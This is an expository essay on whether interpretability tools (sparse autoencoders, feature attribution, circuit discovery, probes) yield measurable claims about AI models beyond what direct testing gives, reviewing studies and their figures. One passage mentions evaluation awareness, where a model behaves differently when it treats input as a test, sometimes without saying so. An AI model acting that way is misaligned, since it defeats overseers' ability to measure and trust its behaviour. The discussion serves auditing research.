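# Whether interpretability tools yield measurable claims about AI models that direct testing does not

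## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability, also called explainability, is the study of how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. Its methods explain an output using the input, the numbers the model computes along the way, or the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Some writers use one term for explanations of a whole model and the other for explanations of a single decision, but the methods overlap heavily and both terms refer to the same subject. The main alternative is direct testing, which means running the model on many inputs and counting the results.

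Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 customer questions and finds 30 wrong answers. The failure rate is 3%, and sampling theory puts the true rate for questions of that kind between about 2% and 4%. This result doesn't explain why the model failed on those 30 questions, and it doesn't establish the failure rate for other kinds of questions. Researchers who use interpretability tools typically claim to explain why the model fails or to predict what it will do elsewhere. It is disputed how often they can put a number on such a claim, and how often the tester could get the same number by running the model more.

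### Two kinds of access

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box method also uses its internal values, weights, or gradients, which measure how much an output would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that white-box access lets an outside auditor run stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what it can do. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and the developer's test results.

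The case for black-box testing is older and simpler. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that any auditor should be able to do. It works the same way whatever the model looks like inside, an auditor can repeat it easily, and its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A tester's 1,000 questions may be unrepresentative, but the model certainly gave those 1,000 answers. White-box methods have to be shown to be faithful, because an explanation of the answers can be false.

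### The tools

A language model processes text as small pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so researchers can split a final prediction into contributions from the separate parts of the model (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

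A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. Single neurons seldom represent one concept well, since a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

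A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Zhang and colleagues give the standard form. For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes feature strengths $a$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

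Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$, where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers. The features have no labels, so someone must name them by looking at the texts on which they are strong. The copy is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the copies replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Findings about an SAE may therefore not hold for the model itself.

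Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. "Feature" is used here in an older sense, to mean a part of the input such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. One common version, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one, so the scores sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs on those two inputs.

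A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to carry out a given task. Researchers look for one by switching a component off (ablation) or replacing its value with the value from another run (patching), then measuring how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known experiment on a model that links the Space Needle to Seattle. The experimenters added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the probability of "Seattle" fell sharply, then restored the clean internal values one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

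A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Steering means changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, to see how its output changes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) writes the operation as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $h$ is the activation, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. If a direction represents politeness, adding it should make the text more polite. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the same steering can work on one input and fail, or have unintended effects, on another.

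*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a growing group of verbalization methods, which decode activations into natural language. The explanations they generate are easy to read but may contain confabulations, which are false statements that read like findings.

### Where the question comes from

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, researchers from OpenAI, Google Brain, universities and policy institutes considered what evidence an AI developer could offer outsiders who had no reason to take its word (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They listed interpretability as a possible source of such evidence, along with external audits, activity logs and secure hardware, and recommended that developers and funders support interpretability research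 aimed at risk assessment and auditing.

In one of their illustrations of what they hoped for, an image classifier labels a picture "wolf", and a feature attribution method shows that the label came from the snow in the background and from nothing about the animal. The user can then infer from the explanation of this one picture that the classifier will probably get other snowy pictures wrong, including ones that nobody has yet shown it.

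Brundage and colleagues also recognised that such inferences are hard to check. An explanation should reflect how the model behaves, and testing whether it does requires ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the tool under test. They found that ground truth was lacking for the behaviour of AI systems, and remarked that anyone who could reliably anticipate a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need an interpretability method. They warned that misleading explanations could create "unjustified trust". They also conceded, in favour of direct testing, that people may reasonably use a model they cannot interpret if it has a long enough record of past performance.

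Six months later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), two researchers at Facebook AI Research, complained more sharply in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied on intuition and attractive pictures and too rarely stated hypotheses that could fail. They cared about quantification because a hypothesis may well be impossible to refute if nobody can quantify it.

They illustrated what they wanted by strengthening one very weak hypothesis in three steps. The hypothesis is about neurons that respond selectively to some property of an image, such as curves. In the very weak version, these neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions, a claim no experiment could contradict. The weak version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons if selectivity matters. That prediction could fail, but it includes no baseline for how many such neurons would appear by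 chance, and finding them would show little about what they do. In the average version, switching off selective neurons should lower the network's accuracy. In the strong version, switching off curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strong version also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread over many neurons. If so, removing those patterns should do more damage than removing single neurons.

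The strong version is still a prediction about an altered network. An auditor would learn a good deal from it about how the network works, but rather little about how the unaltered network will handle new images. A hypothesis can therefore meet Leavitt and Morcos's standard without answering the auditor's question.

Their advice has had limited effect. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as introducing a new method and 11% as formally defining what the explanation was for. The team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of those, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter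 much. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

### What would count as such a claim

A claim is measurable if it contains a number that observation could contradict. "This classifier relies on the background" contains no such number. It becomes measurable if restated as "This classifier's accuracy falls by at least 20 points when grass replaces the snow in the background", because someone can replace the snow and measure the change in accuracy.

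The number must also concern behaviour, meaning what the model outputs on a stated set of inputs. Numbers about internals are easier to get but can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos describe a "sentiment neuron" that researchers found in a text model, whose activity tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest later switched it off, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. An accurate measurement of how closely the neuron tracked sentiment could therefore still have been a poor guide to what the network would do without it.

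Lee and colleagues defend claims about a model's internals by arguing that two models can behave identically while one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. They are right that this can happen, but if the shortcuts are brittle, the second model must go wrong on some inputs. Until someone specifies which inputs and how often, the claim is only about mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar demand when they define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

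"New" means that the people using the tool did not already know the answer. Much interpretability research recovers behaviour that was already known, which is a reasonable way to test a tool but adds nothing to what people know about the model. Model organisms are models that one team trains to have a known property so that tools can be tested on them. They are an intermediate case, because the property can be new to a second team that has to find it.

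The hardest part of the question is "that direct testing does not", which has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, no practical amount of running the model would produce the number. Very rare failures are one example. A tester who sees no failure in $n$ independent runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, so 1,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a billion would take three billion clean runs. Another example is a guarantee over every possible input. Brundage and colleagues noted that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement, can give assurances that testing cannot, though the techniques for machine learning were then in their infancy. A third example is evaluation awareness, where a model treats its input as a test. If it behaves differently for that reason, more tests only measure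 the test behaviour more precisely. When the awareness is unverbalized, the model's text doesn't mention it, so the tester can't count how often it occurs.

On the weak reading, direct testing could produce the same number but would take more work. The wolf classifier is an example. A tester could collect pictures of dogs in snow without an attribution method, which only saves them from having to guess that snow is the problem. That could save a lot of work when there are thousands of plausible guesses, but someone has to measure the work with and without the method before anyone can believe it does.

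### Four questions for any such claim

1. What is the number?
2. What outcome, independent of the tool, checks it?
3. What does a rival without the tool achieve on the same budget?
4. Does the claim hold on new inputs and new models?

The first question alone rules out many explanations. The second raises the ground-truth problem again. Researchers can get around it by writing down a forecast before running the model, planting the answer in a model organism, or working with a model small enough to check exhaustively. Each method has drawbacks. For instance, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a very small model may have little in common with a commercial one.

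The third question needs a baseline, the simpler method against which a tool is compared on the same task. If investigators find a planted flaw in 50% of attempts with the baseline alone and in 60% once they add the tool, the tool's uplift is 10 percentage points. The budget for each method has to include model runs, computing time, labelled examples and hours of skilled work. Leaving out the resources used to train an SAE, for example, would make its comparison with prompting unfair. The baseline can be a black-box method or one that uses the model's internals. For an SAE, the natural baseline is often a plain probe on the same activations. Researchers disagree about whether a tool must beat the baseline to be worth having.

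The fourth question matters because a tool's results can depend on the data used to build it. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-style text have one. An auditor who used the first kind might conclude that the model had no mechanism for refusing them. Statistical checks address a related worry about circuits, that repeating the same analysis will yield a different explanation.

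For the wolf classifier, the number would be its error rate on snowy pictures compared with its error rate on other pictures, and it would be checked using new photographs of dogs in snow. The rival method would be for a tester to sort the classifier's known mistakes by background, which might take an hour. The last step would be to try the same prediction on other wolf classifiers. Brundage and colleagues offered the case as an illustration and gave no figures.

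## Feature attribution in image and tabular models

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built a real counterpart to the wolf classifier. They trained it on a biased set of wolf and husky photographs and found that it consistently used the background. They asked people whether they trusted the classifier before and after showing them explanations of its answers, and the explanations helped people notice the bias. Colin, Fel and colleagues recount the experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), where they also report measurements from a similar case.

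A feature attribution supports claims that a model relies on a particular part of the input. Its scores are informative about the model's behaviour only if someone can use them to predict what the model will do on other inputs.

### How the methods produce their scores

A gradient heatmap, also called a saliency map, shows how sensitive an image classifier's output is to each pixel. If $S(x)$ is the score the classifier gives to one class, such as "wolf", then its sensitivity to pixel $x_i$ is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$. The heatmap colours each pixel by the size of this gradient.

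Raw gradients look noisy, so researchers have built many variants:

- SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of several copies of the image with random noise added.
- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. Integrated gradients, described earlier, is a close relative.
- GradCAM takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map of regions.
- Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as the calculation passes back through the network. Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by GradCAM's.

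LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced, doesn't need gradients. It makes altered copies of one input, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used 1,000 altered copies per LIME explanation when they compared several attribution methods in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*.

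SHAP takes the difference between a model's output on one input and its average output, and divides it among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. Suppose a loan model uses only income and debts, its average score is 0.5, and one applicant gets 0.9. Given only her income, the model's average output would be 0.7, and given only her debts, it would be 0.6. Adding income first raises the output by 0.2, and adding it after debts raises it by 0.3, so income gets the average, 0.25. Debts get 0.15 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to the difference of 0.4. With more features, SHAP averages over all the orders in which they could be added, or estimates that average.

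LIME and the general form of SHAP are black-box methods because they use only a model's inputs and outputs. They test the model directly and systematically, then summarize the results. Gradient methods need white-box access.

### The horse classifier

The best-known early success came from Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019. They made heatmaps for a classifier trained to recognise horses in a standard collection of photographs. On some horse pictures, the heatmap was strongest on a text tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the team removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier detected a horse.

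The ordinary accuracy score did not reveal the problem, because the test photographs came from the same collection. The heatmaps drew the team's attention to the corner and so suggested which edit to try, but the team established that the classifier used the tag by editing pictures, which is direct testing. A tester who covered up one region at a time might also have found the tag, so without a measured comparison the case is only an anecdote in favour of the weak reading.

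### Heatmaps from randomised networks

Judging a heatmap by whether it looks sensible, as people usually do, can be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model or training data. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output.

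They then proposed two tests. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the training set, though it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method explains what a network has learned, its heatmaps for the original and randomised networks should be very different.

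Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the weight-randomisation test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. The result is often summarised as "heatmaps barely change when the weights are randomised", which is too broad. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. An analyst who looked at the picture could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation, while a computer comparison of the signed scores would have revealed the problem.

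Later work narrowed the finding further. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the data. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted that object and produced a visibly different map for a random network.

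The test is good at ruling out faulty methods, and researchers have since used randomised networks to check circuits and sparse autoencoders too. But passing it is weak evidence that a heatmap is correct, because a heatmap can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong about what the model relies on.

### Cues that nobody suspects

An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on a source tag can paste the tag onto other pictures and count how often the model's output changes. An attribution method would add most when the auditor doesn't yet suspect any particular feature.

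In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users detect spurious cues they don't already know about. A spurious cue correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The team added such cues to image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them, so they knew what the explanations should reveal. They then assessed three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, scores for human-chosen concepts, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an answer. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also falsely indicated that some models depended on a cue.

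The false alarms are arguably a worse problem than the misses. An auditor can still use a tool that misses things if its positive findings are reliable, but here each positive finding needs a direct test.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, stated in its subtitle, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Both papers compare explanations from models trained with the cue to explanations from models trained without it. This is a sensible way to measure a method's sensitivity, but an auditor normally has only one model and can't make this comparison.

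### Whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim, with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting, so participants had to rely on a rule they had learned. One group studied without heatmaps, and a control group studied with maps computed from the picture alone, which contained no information about the classifier.

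Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants after screening. The wolf task used a classifier that was biased towards backgrounds and wrong on half of the pictures, so a participant who simply named the animal would score 50%. In the leaf task, the classifier separated two plant families that a non-expert can't tell apart by shape. The fox task used two kinds of fox that a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. The table gives the percentage of the classifier's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

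| What participants saw while studying | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion (covering regions in turn) | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| GradCAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

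On the wolf task, GradCAM's uplift was about 21 percentage points. This number is about behaviour, and it was checked on new pictures against people who had seen the same pictures and answers without the tool. The wolf example lacked a result of this kind. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant gains on the wolf task. The significant gains on leaves were about 8 to 10 points, and no method helped on foxes.

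Unfaithful heatmaps probably did not cause the failure on foxes, since Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps that scored better on a standard test of faithfulness were no more useful to people. Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which regions influenced the classifier but not what in those regions mattered. Learning that the ears mattered doesn't help much if both foxes have ears and the difference lies in their shape. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. That pattern comes from only three tasks, but it fits the wolf result, since snow and grass are easy to tell apart once someone knows to look at the background.

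The baseline was also rather weak. People without heatmaps had only 15 pictures with the classifier's answers to learn from, and the session took five to eight minutes. A tester with a few hundred pictures and a spreadsheet might well have noticed the snow. The 21-point advantage shows that heatmaps help people learn faster from very few examples, which is useful, but nobody measured whether it would persist if testers had a realistic number of pictures and amount of time.

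### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The experiments leave open whether better methods could avoid these failures. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can't be guaranteed to do so. These methods are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a blank image or an average over the data. It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. If the class of possible models is also moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, inferring a model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

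A small example shows how completeness causes trouble. Take two models with a single input:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. With $x=0$ as the baseline, a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases, since the only input must receive the whole change. But the slope of $f$ at $x=1$ is 1, while the slope of $g$ is $3-4=-1$. If $x$ rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether raising the input will raise or lower the output. If the input were an applicant's income, advice based on the score would help her under one model and hurt her under the other.

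The condition on the class of models matters because if the auditor knew that the model was a straight line, a score of 1 would determine its slope. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they are not complete. At $x=1$ they would correctly give 1 for $f$ and $-1$ for $g$, though only for changes small enough that the slope stays roughly the same.

Running the model once more, at $x=1.1$, also answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend essentially this approach, defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods. Their theorem doesn't contradict the wolf result, because a method with no general guarantee can still work on a particular classifier. But it does mean that a method's success on some models can't be assumed to extend to another without testing.

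*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring features in groups can avoid the problem.

### Explanations scored as predictors

Researchers and practitioners still use these methods despite the doubts. In a survey of 34 of them by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project, and together they had used 16 techniques. More had chosen a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) than because rigorous research backed it (29.4%). Three quarters said explanations had helped at least moderately, but 23.5% had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

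A September 2026 preprint by Selbæk and Hammer is the newest attempt to check feature attributions quantitatively. They reason that a true account of what a model does with each feature should be enough to reconstruct the model's outputs. For each feature, they drew a curve showing how its attribution score varied with its value. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each feature's effect off its curve and added the effects up. They fitted nothing except the overall level, so a good result can't come from a learning algorithm compensating for a poor explanation.

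The study tested SHAP and LIME alongside two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a given value in every row of the data, runs the model and averages the outputs. Accumulated local effects does something similar over small intervals. The tests covered 13 real tabular datasets, 9 synthetic designs and 4 types of model.

On the real datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the model's outputs on unseen data, compared with 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method did worse than a constant guess, so the scores depend on what the explanations contain.

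They also compared the rebuilt predictors with the true outcomes using AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The original black-box models averaged 0.917. An interpretable model that adds up one smooth curve per feature, fitted directly to the outcomes, scored 0.900. Among the rebuilt predictors, the one derived from SHAP scored 0.895, partial dependence 0.890, accumulated local effects 0.870 and LIME 0.845. Plain linear regression on the raw features scored 0.883.

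Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, since the user keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. The same figures also support a less favourable reading, because their method adds up one effect per feature and can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. They attribute the black box's remaining advantage to those interactions, so the explanations leave out the part of the model's behaviour that justified using a black box. Two-feature curves could capture some of that behaviour, but the study didn't include them.

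One control experiment is relevant to the comparison with direct testing because it used no attribution method. The researchers grouped the data by each feature's value, averaged the model's outputs in each group and used those averages as curves. After they fitted a weight to each curve, the averages reproduced 78.1% of the variation in the model's outputs, compared with 80.5% for partial dependence and 82.3% for SHAP. SHAP's advantage over the averages was statistically reliable but only about four percentage points. Its lead over partial dependence disappeared on synthetic designs with independent features, where partial dependence is provably the best possible sum of one-feature effects.

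Selbæk and Hammer also left one dataset out of the averages because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the result dominated every average. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

They also tested the metrics that researchers use to grade explanations, by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each metric rated the intact version better. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time, and their own metric did so 96.7% of the time. Two others, which reward explanations for concentrating on few features, did so only about a third of the time, so a researcher using either to choose between explanations would usually have picked the damaged one.

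## Circuit explanations under repeated analysis

Unlike feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, a circuit claim is about the parts of the model, usually that certain components carry out a certain task. Researchers support such a claim by altering the network, so it goes beyond what a black-box method could establish. But two competent researchers may look for the same circuit and find different components, and then it is unclear what either has learned.

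### How a circuit is found

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Researchers draw an edge between two components when one can read what the other has added to the model's running total, and usually define a circuit as a subset of these edges.

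A common test task is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A search for the circuit goes roughly like this:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence that lacks the clue, for instance with a third name in place of the second "John", and store those activations too.
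3. Run the clean sentence again, but give one edge its value from the corrupted run.
4. Delete the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise keep it, then move on to the next edge.
5. Run the model with only the surviving edges carrying clean values, and compare its output with the full model's.

ACDC, a widely used automated method, tests edges one at a time by patching corrupted values into a clean run. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of all the edges at once. Corrupting values tests whether components are necessary for the behaviour. Researchers can also restore clean values during a corrupted run to test whether the components are sufficient.

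In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) evaluated their circuits with four standard scores. Here $C$ is the set of edges in the circuit, $E$ is the set of all edges in the model, and $p_C$ and $p_E$ are the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model.

- Faithfulness is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_E \,\|\, p_C)$ over the test inputs. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match.
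- Sufficiency is the circuit's accuracy on the task.
- Necessity is the accuracy that remains after corrupting the circuit's edges, so a low score is good.
- Minimality is $|C|/|E|$, the share of edges in the circuit.

The team searched for the circuits behind a simple copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The five ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits scored very well. In the largest model, they used 2.8% of the edges (connections between components) on average. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Corrupting a circuit's edges left at most one correct answer in 225, and every circuit outperformed 100 random ones of the same size.

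Running the models is enough to measure how well they copy, and the four larger ones did so with at least 92.9% accuracy. The circuit explanation adds claims about how they copy and what happens when someone damages them.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that covers the system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether a circuit could serve as evidence in such a filing. The circuit would need to hold up when a second analyst examined the same system with the same tool but different, equally defensible settings.

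The study used GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, and indirect object identification. The model has 32,491 edges under the study's definition. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective that guides the search
- what replaces a switched-off value, such as zero or an average
- how to corrupt the sentences
- the metric that scores the circuit
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
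- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects the prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan and the pass marks before the main run. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into one of nine possible statements about where the computation happens (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).

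The main result is the flip rate $F$, the probability that two analyses drawn at random lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses lead to statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Pairs of analyses disagreed 73.2% of the time, above the 20% limit Mahale had set. If nine statements had been equally common, the rate would have been about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the analyses, followed by "late layers, sparse" with 28.5%. In total, 47.9% of the analyses pointed to early layers, 43.6% to late layers and 8.5% to middle layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

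Agreeing on one setting in advance wouldn't have solved the problem. The flip rate was still 59.4% with the scoring metric fixed, and above 70% with any one of the other six choices fixed instead.

However, the 73% figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree, because much of it reflects circuit size. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which the published counts imply was "early layers, distributed". These circuits therefore make up more than half of the analyses that pointed to early layers, but each contains nearly a third of the network's edges, so it barely narrows down the location. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That is still above the limit, but it is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about location.

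Some of the circuits were also poor. A third of them had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of the examples right, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between two names. Few analysts would report such a circuit. These circuits may have been accepted because the comprehensiveness metric measures the damage from removing a circuit, not what the circuit can do alone. Only 13 of 3,960 analyses failed that metric, while 78% failed the sufficiency metric.

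The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on a Pythia model but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. Even so, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who presents a single circuit as the explanation of a behaviour.

### Comparison with random networks

Mahale's circuits did carry some information. Statements based on them flipped on 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for the same number of randomly chosen edges. A stricter control is to apply the whole method to a network that has learned nothing, as researchers had earlier done with heatmaps.

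*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The mistake was to run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper proposes a test for similar false findings in AI. The researcher randomises the network's weights $B$ times, repeats the full analysis on each random network, and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

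$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in a trained model, then repeats the search in 100 randomised copies. In 12 of them, the best circuit scores at least as well as the original, so $p = 13/101$, or about 0.13. If the method's results depended only on the architecture and the data, a score this high would occur about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that training produced the circuit. With 100 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01.

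The paper's own experiments applied the test to probes. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m for the locations of places around the world. The model's initial representations of the place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something.

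Probes score well on random networks because much of the information about the input words survives to the output. A probe that beats guessing may therefore only be recovering information that was already in the input.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In the larger models, the accuracy scores for these judgements were very similar for trained and random networks. A control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared scored near chance.

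Many of the features from random networks responded to a single word, such as "small" or "trainers", which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but not in those of random ones. Their result is that a high average description score isn't evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained models, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real there. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, so the finding doesn't apply equally at every scale.

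### Explanations that the data cannot separate

A circuit can pass every comparison with random networks and still have rivals that fit equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to settle three things before they make a claim:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question
- the interventions they may use to measure it
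- the equivalence class, meaning all the explanations that those measurements can't tell apart.

A quantity is identifiable if the permitted measurements are enough to determine it. The team compares the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which can be done with a magnet but not by looking at the filings or weighing them.

The framework also separates three kinds of question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a researcher can ask whether some activations correlate with refusal, whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, or whether changing them would have made it refuse one particular prompt. Evidence that answers one of these questions doesn't settle the ones after it. Patching usually answers the second, averaged over a set of prompts. Describing a circuit as "the refusal circuit" goes further, because it implies that the model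 has no other route to the same behaviour.

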